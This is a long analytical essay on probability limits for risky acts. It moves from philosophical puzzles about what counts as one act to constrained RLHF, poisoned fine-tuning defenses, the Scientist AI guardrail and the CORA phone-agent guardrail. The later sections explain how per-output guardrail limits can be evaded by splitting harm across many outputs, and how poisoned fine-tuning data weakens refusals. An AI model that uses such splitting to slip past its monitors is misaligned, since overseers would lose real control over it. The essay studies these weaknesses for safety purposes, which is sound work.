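A planner can calculate a risk budget only if it knows the probabilities, and an agent that learns them by trial and error takes the risks it is trying to measure. It would need about 300 trials without a violation to be 95% confident that an act's risk is below 1%. If the true risk is 0.4%, there is a 70% chance of at least one violation during those trials. An agent that knows only that the risk is no more than 1% can be sure of staying within a 1% budget for only one trial, and it learns almost nothing from that trial.

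*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies the problem when the probabilities are unknown. It sets a limit on the total cost of a run and a limit on the chance of exceeding it, which rules out a policy that has a low average cost but is occasionally disastrous. Its policies can depend on the run so far as well as the current state, because an agent that is close to the cost limit may need to act differently from one that has incurred no cost.

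*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents two algorithms for training language models from people's judgments of how helpful and harmless the models' answers are. It proves that both converge to the best policy that meets a minimum level of harmlessness, and that the number of human judgments they need grows at a manageable rate. Convergence doesn't ensure that the policies tried during training are safe. The minimum also applies to average harmlessness, so it doesn't cap the probability of a seriously harmful conversation. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds the minimum by a definite margin, but not every problem has such a policy, as the two hydropower reservoirs showed.

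## What counts as one act, from 2017

Engineers state a risk limit together with the exposure it covers. The FAA's one in a billion applies to a flight hour, HSE's levels apply to a year, and a mission planner's budget applies to one run from start to end. Philosophers usually apply a limit such as 0.1% to "an act", and no one can use that limit to judge behavior without first deciding how much of it counts as one act.

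Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year for 50 years, in 10-mile trips, and driving like hers kills someone once per 100 million miles. That rate is a round number of the same order as the American death rate.

| What counts as one act | Miles | Chance of killing someone | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 10 | 1 in 10 million | permits | permits |
| A year of driving | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forbids | permits |
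| A lifetime of driving | 500,000 | 1 in 200 | forbids | forbids |

Her driving is the same in every row. To keep her lifetime total within 0.1%, she would have to give up four-fifths of her driving.

### Whose average

The rate of one death per 100 million miles is an average over many kinds of driving, and tonight's trip also belongs to narrower groups. Suppose the limit is 1 in 2 million per trip. The driver is 20 and going home after midnight, but she has a clean record and a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The frequencies below are invented.

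| Group of ten-mile trips | Frequency of killing someone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1 in 10 million | permits |
| Trips after midnight by drivers under 21 | 1 in 1 million | forbids |
| Trips by drivers with clean records and automatic braking | 1 in 20 million | permits |

All three figures can be correct. A group that matches her in every respect seems fairer, but it may contain too few trips to give a reliable frequency. The narrowest group contains only tonight's trip, so its frequency is either 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

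Many regard the reference class problem as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that defining probability as the agent's credence, or degree of belief, doesn't solve it. If any consistent set of credences will do, the driver can make her trip permissible by feeling sure of her skill, and it is unclear why anyone should be guided by such a number. If her credence has to fit the evidence, she must decide which of the three frequencies is relevant. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that "1 in 1 million, given a young driver after midnight" no longer conflicts with the other figures, but he concedes that she still has to choose which one to act on.

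Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities as credences about individual patients. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. These tools help an insurer or a regulator more than they help a driver deciding whether to go home tonight.

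### Dividing the possibilities

Theories that ignore small probabilities also face the problem that their verdicts can depend on how finely outcomes are described. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Suppose they may ignore any possibility below 0.3%. Boris may not test his missile, because he can't ignore a 0.4% chance of killing 100 civilians. Doris may test hers, because each of her two possible outcomes has only a 0.2% chance and she can ignore both.

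An agent could ignore any risk, however large, by dividing it finely enough. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes the same objection in *Duty and Doubt*, using the example of a firefighter planning a controlled burn. The firefighter could divide "the weather turns dangerous" by wind speed and temperature until the probability of each version falls below the cut-off.

Barrington argues against lowering the cut-off whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely, using the example of a third commander, Morris. His missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he may test it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of 400 equally likely prizes. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.25%, and with a cut-off of 0.3% he would have to ignore every possible outcome. A cut-off low enough to include the prizes also includes the malfunction, so the offer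 of a prize makes the test impermissible.

Lee-Stronach's cut-off, which compares each outcome with the most likely one, has a similar defect. Suppose a test has a 99.8% chance of being safe and a 0.2% chance of being deadly. The deadly outcome is about 0.2% as likely as the safe one, so a relative cut-off of 0.3% excludes it. But if the agent describes the safe outcome as two outcomes, one for each way an irrelevant coin could land, each has a probability of 49.9%. The deadly outcome is then about 0.4% as likely as either of them, which is above the cut-off, so the risk counts again.

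Defenders of cut-offs also face a problem if they move the cut-off to suit the options. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. She has turned one dose pink with a chemical that raises the chance to 1 in a million. She may ignore both risks, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. Lowering the cut-off to 1 in 50 million gives her one. But suppose a blue vaccine with a risk of 1 in a billion becomes available. To make it the best choice, the defender has to lower the cut-off below 1 in 100 million. The ordinary dose, previously better than no vaccine, is now worse than none, although neither option has changed.

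Perhaps each act should have its own cut-off. Barrington tests this idea with an example in which you have promised not to play the trumpet while a housemate is at home. The chance that he is home tonight is 1 in 365, and you may ignore any chance below 1 in 350, so you may play. A rich friend then offers you a bet that pays you $1 billion if the housemate is home and costs you a penny if he isn't. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but you would refuse it if you ignored the chance of winning. With separate cut-offs, you could ignore that chance when deciding whether to play and count it when deciding whether to bet.

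The friend then offers you a gold trumpet and a silver one, and playing the gold one means accepting the bet. Gold is obviously better. But if you ignore the possibility that your housemate is home, playing the gold one costs you a penny and gains you nothing, and if you count that possibility, the infinite badness of breaking your promise rules out gold. Barrington concludes that no cut-off works for this act.

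His argument assumes that playing the gold trumpet is one act. Someone who treats it as two, playing and betting, can apply a different cut-off to each and get the right answer, but they need a rule for when one movement contains two acts. A simpler approach, close to what Barrington recommends, is to ignore no possibilities and limit each option's total probability of a violation. Playing either trumpet has a 0.27% chance of breaking the promise, just below the limit of 0.29%, and expected value then favors gold. Boris and Doris each have a total risk of 0.4%, so neither may test. The clinician may use either dose, and will choose the safer one if she gives a death any weight. The objections therefore defeat cut-offs on separate possibilities but not a limit on an act's total risk, provided someone can say where the act begins and ends.

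### Kinds of act instead of amounts of risk

Tenenbaum denies that deontologists must multiply probabilities by values, and rejects both finite penalties and limits that vary with the seriousness of a duty. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to produce as much of some value as possible. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a 10% chance of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as telling one.

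In his view, moral rules apply to what people do intentionally, and what they can do intentionally depends on what they know. A man who has forgotten what he promised his wife can't intentionally keep the promise. He may buy yogurt because it is most likely to be what he promised, but that is a different act, and the likelihood alone doesn't make it his duty, which was to find out what he had promised. Likewise, a host whose guest may be vegetarian has to ask until she knows, and can't escape the duty by not calling. A deontologist can therefore object to the driver who leaves the phone unanswered to protect her permission to drive.

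Risky acts fall into kinds, such as killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk. One may endanger a person only for a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods. The boundaries between these kinds are vague, and Tenenbaum doubts that they depend on probability alone. He describes himself as a below-average driver and a very bad shot, so a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fires at from ten meters away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering. Vagueness explains why a shooter can't make a forbidden shot permissible by moving his aim a millimeter so that he is very slightly less likely to hit a bystander.

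Small risks can add up to a more serious kind of act. Firing a six-chamber revolver with four bullets in it at Mary has a 67% chance of killing her. Firing six revolvers with one bullet in each has almost the same chance, and so does firing 220 guns that each have one bullet in 200 chambers, a risk of 0.5% per shot. Tenenbaum sees no moral difference between that series and the single shot. But running a justice system is an essentially different act from conducting a trial, so a near-certainty of some wrongful convictions doesn't make running the system the same as knowingly punishing an innocent person.

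His most useful case lies between these. An employee takes his dog to work, where one unknown colleague has a serious allergy that matters only if she gets stuck in the elevator with the dog. The employee later becomes the elevator operator. If each ride has a 1-in-a-million chance of harming her, the total risk is 0.04% for the 440 rides a year he took as a passenger and 4.3% for the 44,000 he takes as an operator. Tenenbaum holds that the operator may bring the dog on any one day but not every day. Once he knows that he will keep bringing it, he can't excuse himself by considering one ride at a time. This view rejects agglomeration, and Tenenbaum regards that as an advantage. Tenenbaum compares the operator to a careful cyclist who rides to one concert but sensibly decides not to ride to a job at the same venue every day for ten years.

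The view supplies no test for when a series is "essentially different" from its parts, so people who want to divide or combine a risk can argue for whichever answer suits them. It also gives the operator no way to decide on which days to leave the dog at home, since no single day's act is wrong.

The third concerns knowledge. Tenenbaum imagines charging children to pet a llama that he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that llama saliva would leave one child in agony for life. He should now refuse that child, although his evidence about the llama is the same. He answers that with the higher stakes, he may no longer know that the llama won't spit, but he doesn't claim to settle whether stakes can affect knowledge in this way. If they can, whether someone knows enough to act depends on both the chance of a mistake and how bad the mistake would be, which comes close to the sloping limit he wanted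 to avoid.

### The same choice again and again

Lazar keeps the multiplication but drops the duty to choose the best option. He compares three trolley cases. You may divert a trolley from ten people onto two. If you can save either ten strangers or your son, you may save your son. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley onto two people. These judgments conflict on a single scale, because if your son can outweigh ten people and ten outweigh two, he should also outweigh two.

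Lazar therefore separates the power of a reason to justify an act from its power to require one. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but can't require you to let your son die. On one version of his rule, an act is permissible if all the reasons for it outweigh the requiring reasons against it, with both weighted by probability. A small risk of killing someone then counts a little, and there is no cut-off.

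Even so, how a risk is divided into acts can matter. Lazar thinks killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it seemed beforehand that the victim was innocent. Suppose such a killing counts as 1,000 deaths when that probability was close to zero, rising steadily to 2,000 when innocence was certain. One act with a 50% risk of killing an innocent person then has a weight of 750 (0.5 × 1,500). Ten acts with a 5% risk each have the same expected number of such killings but a total weight of only 525 (10 × 0.05 × 1,050), so an agent could make a risk count for less by dividing it. Lazar acknowledges that moral theory needs an account of choices over time, because options can get one verdict when judged separately and another when judged as a set.

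Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, gives a case of this kind. Anton will kill his captives unless you toss a coin. If it lands heads, the game ends and they live. If it lands tails, he kills someone else and you face the same choice again. Someone who always tosses can expect

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 death.

After ten deaths, the calculation for the future is the same as it was at the start, so a simple expected-value rule that allows the first toss also allows the eleventh. A probability threshold does no better if it limits the chance of causing any death. That chance is 50% for both a single toss and a policy of tossing forever, even though the policy has twice as many expected deaths.

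Lazar thinks the obvious remedy, a fixed budget, is too severe if it means stopping after the first death. *Moral Sunk Costs* (Lazar 2018) explains why with a trolley heading towards five people. Pulling a lever either stops the trolley or sends it around a loop, where it kills one person and returns to the start. Assume that saving five people justifies causing at most one death. Once one person has died, a budget forbids another pull, even if the risk of a death is now 0.1% or the next person on the loop would lose only a finger. Ignoring past deaths is too permissive, because it allows someone to keep taking a 50% risk of a death indefinitely to save the same five people.

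Lazar proposes that each death weakens the reason to save the five, but never below a certain minimum. Suppose saving them justifies any risk of killing one person at first, then a risk of up to 60% after one death, 40% after two and 30% after three, and the limit never falls below 20%. If each pull has a 50% risk, you may try twice at most. If the risk is 0.1%, you may keep trying. On this view the attempts form one undertaking, but you needn't stop after the first failure. However, someone has to choose the minimum and how quickly the reason weakens, and decide which attempts share a goal. A general whose assault on a town has killed too many civilians could call the next assault a new objective and start the count again.

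### Five possible units

The table applies a 0.1% limit to five units, using the rate of one death per 100 million miles.

| Unit | Example | Chance of killing someone | Prevents splitting? | Permits the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily movement | One second of driving at 30 mph | 1 in 12 billion | No | Yes |
| Intention | One trip of 10 miles | 1 in 10 million | No, if the agent intends one part at a time | Yes |
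| Plan | A tour of 3,000 miles | 1 in 33,000 | Yes, if the agent planned the parts together | Yes |
| Policy | Commuting 20 miles a day for 40 years | 1 in 570 | Yes, for repeated acts of one kind | No |
| Lifetime | All of a person's driving | 1 in 200 | Yes | No |

A single bodily movement is too small to have a benefit that can be weighed against its risk. A second of driving, for example, is useful only as part of a trip. Intentions have a purpose, but an agent can form them one at a time, so the risk of each can stay below the threshold. A threshold on plans covers the tunnel company that divides its project, but not the elevator operator, who never plans beyond the next ride. A threshold on policies covers him too, but it also forbids an ordinary commute. The total risk also depends on whether the commuter describes her policy as driving to work, driving in general or driving to work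 in the rain.

Separate limits for plans and policies work better here than a single limit. If the limits are 0.1% for a plan and 1% for a policy, the commuter may drive for 40 years, but a single project with a 0.5% chance of killing someone is still forbidden. If the operator's dog could kill his colleague, its 4.3% yearly risk would exceed the policy limit. The risk from Huemer's very cautious courts would also exceed it after about 200 convictions. A deontologist who wants to keep the courts open must either accept Tenenbaum's claim that running an institution is a different kind of act, or apply the policy limit to the risk each person faces.

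## Probability limits in training AI models, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot answers millions of people, so its developers also have to decide how much of its behavior a limit on harm should cover. Most researchers have limited the average harm over a large set of prompts. They treat training as a constrained Markov decision process, often with a single step in which the model reads a prompt, writes a response and receives a score.

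A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on good answers to sample requests. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score any response. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and the people comparing the two have to decide which matters more.

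Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the first ranking and a "cost model" on the second, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Their first formulation was an absolute prohibition, under which no response to any prompt could have a cost above zero. Because this is hard to guarantee for every possible response, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

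maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a penalty λ, which rises while the average is over the limit and falls once it is within it. In effect, it searches for the limit's shadow price during training. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, though a better value may lie somewhere between the seven.

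After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The limit caused only part of this drop, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A limit on the average, like this one, is still the usual choice, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

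### How an average hides harm

Suppose a model gives 100 responses. Of these, 99 are harmless and have a cost of −1 each, and one explains how to poison a water supply and has a cost of 90. The average cost is

(99 × −1 + 90) / 100 = −0.09,

which is within a limit of zero. A model that is slightly rude in every response, at a cost of 0.1 each time, breaks the same limit.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. If costs could never be negative, an average limit would give some protection. With a limit of 1, for example, at most a tenth of responses could have a cost of 10 or more. Negative costs weaken this protection. If a third of a model's responses have a cost of −10, the model can stay within a limit of zero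 even if the other two-thirds have a cost of 5.

Peng and colleagues tested a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. They then counted every negative cost as zero, so that harmless responses could not offset harmful ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. In theory, this change restores the absolute prohibition, because the penalty can grow without limit as long as any response is harmful, but in practice training only brings the model closer to producing no harmful responses.

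### Confidence about the average

Developers can only estimate a model's average harmfulness score from a sample of its responses, so a model that meets the limit on its training prompts may exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF.

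1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Train the model on the rest under a pessimistic limit, which requires the average cost plus a safety margin to be at most τ. The margin grows with the variation in costs.
3. Run the trained model on the reserved prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Accept the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, report that no solution was found, in which case the developers can keep the earlier model.

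The bound comes from Student's t-test:

sample average + t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses, and t depends on the confidence required. The researchers used 4,000 test prompts and a confidence level of 90%, for which t is about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the bound is 0.2 above the sample average. With τ at zero, a model with a sample average of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 fails. The pessimistic limit in the second step makes it more likely that the model will pass.

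The remaining 10% is the highest acceptable chance that the procedure approves a model whose true average cost is over the limit. It does not limit how often an approved model does harm. Suppose half of a model's responses are harmful, with a cost of 9.5, and the other half have a cost of −10.5. The average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10, so the model passes easily. Testing it on more prompts would only make the developers more confident in approving it.

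The same test can limit how often a model responds harmfully if every harmful response has a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0. With τ at 0.01, a model would pass if at most 32 of its 4,000 test responses were harmful, and the developers could be 90% confident that its true rate of harmful responses was below 1%. But Chittepu and colleagues kept the graded costs of Safe RLHF.

Three small models were trained: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini judged the Llama model's responses to 100 new prompts less harmful than those of a Safe RLHF model in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%. It judged them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

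To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, and it never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. This is fairly good evidence, though the runs were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers point out that harmful requests may become more common after release, or people may reword them to avoid detection.

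Members of the same group later addressed rare, severe harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of a model's costs with that of the model before RLHF. They aim for stochastic dominance, as in Tarsney's argument, so the new model should be no more likely than the old one to exceed any given cost. Developers can weight the costs as CVaR or VaR does.

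According to the cost model, 97% of responses were safe with the CVaR weighting, 93% with Safe RLHF and 88% with the VaR weighting. The VaR result varied by about 10 percentage points between three training runs, so its gap from Safe RLHF may be due to chance. The CVaR version had a much smaller advantage over Safe RLHF when an independent judge compared them on a separate set of harmful prompts, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 25%. It was also less helpful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training one model to work at several CVaR levels, so that its operator can choose after training how cautious it should be.

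### A limit on how many examples get worse

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular task, such as answering customers' questions. This can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even if the new training data is harmless. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to prevent this and cites Charnes and Cooper's 1959 paper as the origin of the idea.

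They start with a set of prompts and safe answers. For each example i, they measure how much less likely the safe answer has become:

Δᵢ = log P₀(answer i) − log P(answer i),

where P₀ is the answer's probability under the model before fine-tuning and P is its probability now. Fine-tuning must then satisfy

(share of examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α.

They set τ to 0.1, so an example counts as a violation if its safe answer has become more than about 10% less likely. They set α to 5%, which allows up to 250 violations in 5,000 examples.

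Fine-tuning works by small adjustments, and a count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no indication of which direction to adjust in. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the jump with a ramp, a conservative approximation like Nemirovski and Shapiro's:

average of max(1 + β × (Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α.

They set the slope β to 10. With τ at 0.1, the expression inside the brackets simplifies to 10 × Δᵢ, so the condition becomes

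average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

With these settings, the method in fact limits an average. As in Peng and colleagues' method, examples that improve can't compensate for those that get worse, which they can under an ordinary average limit. More severe violations also count for more. One example with a Δ of 25 would use up the entire allowance for 5,000 examples, whereas under the original constraint it would be one of the 250 permitted violations.

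At each training step, the algorithm checks whether the normal adjustment would keep the model within the limit. If it wouldn't, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that would. This roughly doubles the training time. The check uses a small random batch of examples, so the model can still end up over the limit.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method with Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news articles by topic and solving grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of which they had poisoned by pairing harmful requests with harmful answers. Finally, they gave it 700 new harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier to count the harmful responses. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics, including two rival defenses.

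| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | Harmful responses | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned without a defense | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned with the chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Fine-tuned with SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuned with AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |

The chance constraint kept harmful responses close to their original level but prevented most of the improvement in mathematics. The remaining gain, from 17.0% to 26.7%, is uncertain because the standard deviation across three runs was 11 percentage points. The other tasks were easier. On sentiment, the constrained model responded harmfully to 34.0% of prompts and was 95.7% accurate, compared with 54.6% and 97.3% without a defense.

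### What the 5% covers

A model fine-tuned under a 5% limit gave harmful responses to 36% of the test prompts. The limit applies to examples on which the model got worse, and the model already gave harmful responses to 35% of the prompts before fine-tuning. The method can preserve a model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to 79.4% after learning mathematics under the constraint.

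The tolerated share α also has little effect on actual harm. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α from 1% to 20% on the sentiment task, the rate of harmful responses stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend. They reasonably present this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means a developer can't use α to choose an acceptable rate of harm.

This is partly because the constraint measures the probability of particular safe answers. A model can give a harmful answer to a new prompt while the safe answers in the fixed set remain as likely as before. In another experiment, the researchers started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B made safer by the first stage of a defense called Antibody. It gave harmful responses to 20.4% of the prompts. After fine-tuning on sentiment under the chance constraint, the rate rose to 37.8%. Antibody's own second stage held it to 27.3%, but did worse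 than the constraint on mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their measure misses some of the safety gained in the first stage, and suggest scoring the model's own responses instead.

Even a perfect measure of harm would give only a frequency over a chosen set of prompts, which raises the reference class problem again. A 2% rate of harmful responses could come from a 2% risk on every prompt, or from certain harm on one prompt in 50 and none on the rest. In the second case, the low average does not protect someone who sends one of the dangerous prompts. Users may also send dangerous prompts far more or less often than those prompts appear in the test.

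*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to the violation probability of a single act, by estimating the chance of a harmful response to one particular prompt. Simple sampling would take too long if that chance was one in a million. The method instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful response 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the original. Among 10,000 samples, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as only 1/10,000 of a harmful response. The estimate is therefore

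100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

A developer could compare this figure with a threshold for each prompt, though none of the training methods does this. Such a threshold would still not limit the total harm in use. If people send a model a billion prompts a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the model will give about 1,000 harmful responses a day.

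## Probability limits on what AI systems do, 2025 to 2026

Training changes how often a model behaves badly, but a developer can also check each output before it takes effect. The check can compare an estimated risk with a limit, as a shield does for a self-parking car. Checking a language model's outputs is harder, because harm may come much later and through what people do with an answer.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

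In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for it. The system centers on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data distinguishes facts from claims, so "someone wrote that the drug is safe" is a different statement from "the drug is safe". Training rewards the predictor for fitting a fixed set of data, and never for the effects its predictions have once people see them. Training should therefore not push it to distort its answers to influence events.

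The same predictor also works as a guardrail. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an output, the surrounding software asks the predictor for the probability of that event if it releases the output (p₁) and if it stays silent (p₀). It withholds the output if

log-odds(p₁) − log-odds(p₀) ≥ α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The threshold α applies to one output at a time.

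A separate threshold, A_safe, covers everything the system releases while in use. It limits how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of the harmful event compared with a system that never answers. A predictor that exceeds this limit counts as dangerous. The test uses the probabilities of an ideal reasoner with the same data, because a predictor judged by its own probabilities could pass by underestimating the harm it causes.

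### What a fixed increase allows

Both thresholds apply to an increase relative to silence. An increase of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds, but the same increase in log-odds can add very different amounts of risk, depending on the starting risk.

| Chance of harm if the system stays silent | Chance after an increase of 0.69 | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 |
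| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The guardrail therefore allows very little added risk of disasters that would otherwise be almost impossible, and much more of those that are already fairly likely. If a major cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening anyway and α is 0.69, the guardrail allows a single output to add about 8 percentage points to that chance. A limit of one percentage point on added risk would prevent this, but it would allow an output to make a one-in-a-million catastrophe about 10,000 times as likely. A cautious designer could use both limits.

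The calculation also contains a *de minimis* rule. To avoid infinite log-odds, it raises any probability below a threshold ε to ε. If ε is one in a million, an output that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million counts as no increase. Bengio and colleagues introduce ε for mathematical convenience and leave its value open, but whoever sets it decides which risks the guardrail ignores.

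They also assume that silence is the safe default. This is reasonable for most questions to a forecasting system, but not when a paramedic asks how to treat an overdose. If the patient has a 50% chance of dying without an answer, an answer that leaves a 45% chance passes the test, even if a better one would have left 5%. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious default action.

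### Many acceptable outputs

The splitting problem arises here too. Suppose α is 0.06 and the harmful event starts with a chance of one in a million. The system then releases 100 outputs, each of which raises the log-odds by a further 0.05. Each output passes, but together they raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and brings the chance to roughly 1 in 6,700. After 300 such outputs, the chance is 77%.

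Bengio and colleagues grant the point in a remark on their safety theorem. Many acceptable outputs could add up to a larger effect, so keeping each output within α doesn't guarantee that the total stays within A_safe, even with a perfect predictor. Developers would have to check the total separately or assume it is acceptable. For a limited period of use, they could divide A_safe among the outputs, in fixed shares or as a running budget. The paper leaves open whether the count should restart with each conversation, continue throughout the system's use, or use an α that changes over time.

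None of these is easy. If A_safe is 0.69 and the system gives a million answers, each answer's equal share is 0.00000069, which is probably far smaller than the error in the predictor's estimates. Starting again with each conversation allows larger shares, but someone could then spread a dangerous project over many conversations.

Under the theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group of predictors that score about equally well on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, because causing a specific disaster takes many coordinated mistakes.

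The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one flaw, such as a failure to recognize a certain style of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share could then be close to 1%. The same problem arises with satellites that share a design.

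According to the paper, nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. A search can show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none doesn't prove that R is small. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people's misuse of an honest predictor.

### A calibrated limit for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed step a risk score between 0 and 1. Steps that score at or below a cut-off run automatically. A second model, the Diagnostician, examines the rest and recommends asking the user, making the agent reconsider, or stopping.

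A score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of harm. The researchers therefore set the cut-off using steps that they have already labeled as harmful or harmless, with a method called conformal risk control. For n labeled steps, they choose the highest cut-off that satisfies

(harmful steps that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 999 labeled steps and a target of 5%, the cut-off can let through up to 49 harmful steps. The calculation adds 1 to the number of harmful steps in case the next, unlabeled step is also harmful.

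The method guarantees at most a 5% chance that the next step is both harmful and allowed to run, averaged over the possible sets of labeled steps. This holds even if the Guardian is bad at judging risk, though it will then have to stop more harmless steps. The guarantee requires the next step to be exchangeable with the labeled ones, roughly meaning that it comes from the same mixture of situations and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

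The 5% is a share of all proposed steps, including those the system stops. If an agent proposes 100 steps and 50 of them run, 5 of those 50 can be harmful, which is one in ten. If 3% of an agent's proposed steps are harmful, the system can let every step run and still meet the target.

In a test on 1,075 steps, CORA met its 5% target easily. The table compares its calibrated cut-off with two fixed ones.

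| Cut-off | Steps that ran | Harmful steps that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 (85.77%) | 6 (0.56%) |
| 0.9 | 957 (89.02%) | 20 (1.86%) |
| 0.952, calibrated | 967 (89.95%) | 26 (2.42%) |

All three cut-offs are within the target, and the calibrated one let through the most harm. It allowed 45 more steps than a cut-off of 0.5, and 20 of them were harmful. Few phone owners would accept 20 more harmful steps to get 25 harmless ones. This happens because the method selects the highest cut-off within the target, even if a lower one would be safer. The Mars landing planner similarly used almost all of its allowed risk to shorten the drive by a few meters.

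The guarantee also covers only the steps that pass the Guardian. When the researchers replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules, 8.37% to 8.56% of steps were harmful and still ran, depending on the fixed cut-off. With the trained Diagnostician, the share was 4.37% to 5.21%, so even the full system could slightly exceed 5% without a calibrated cut-off.

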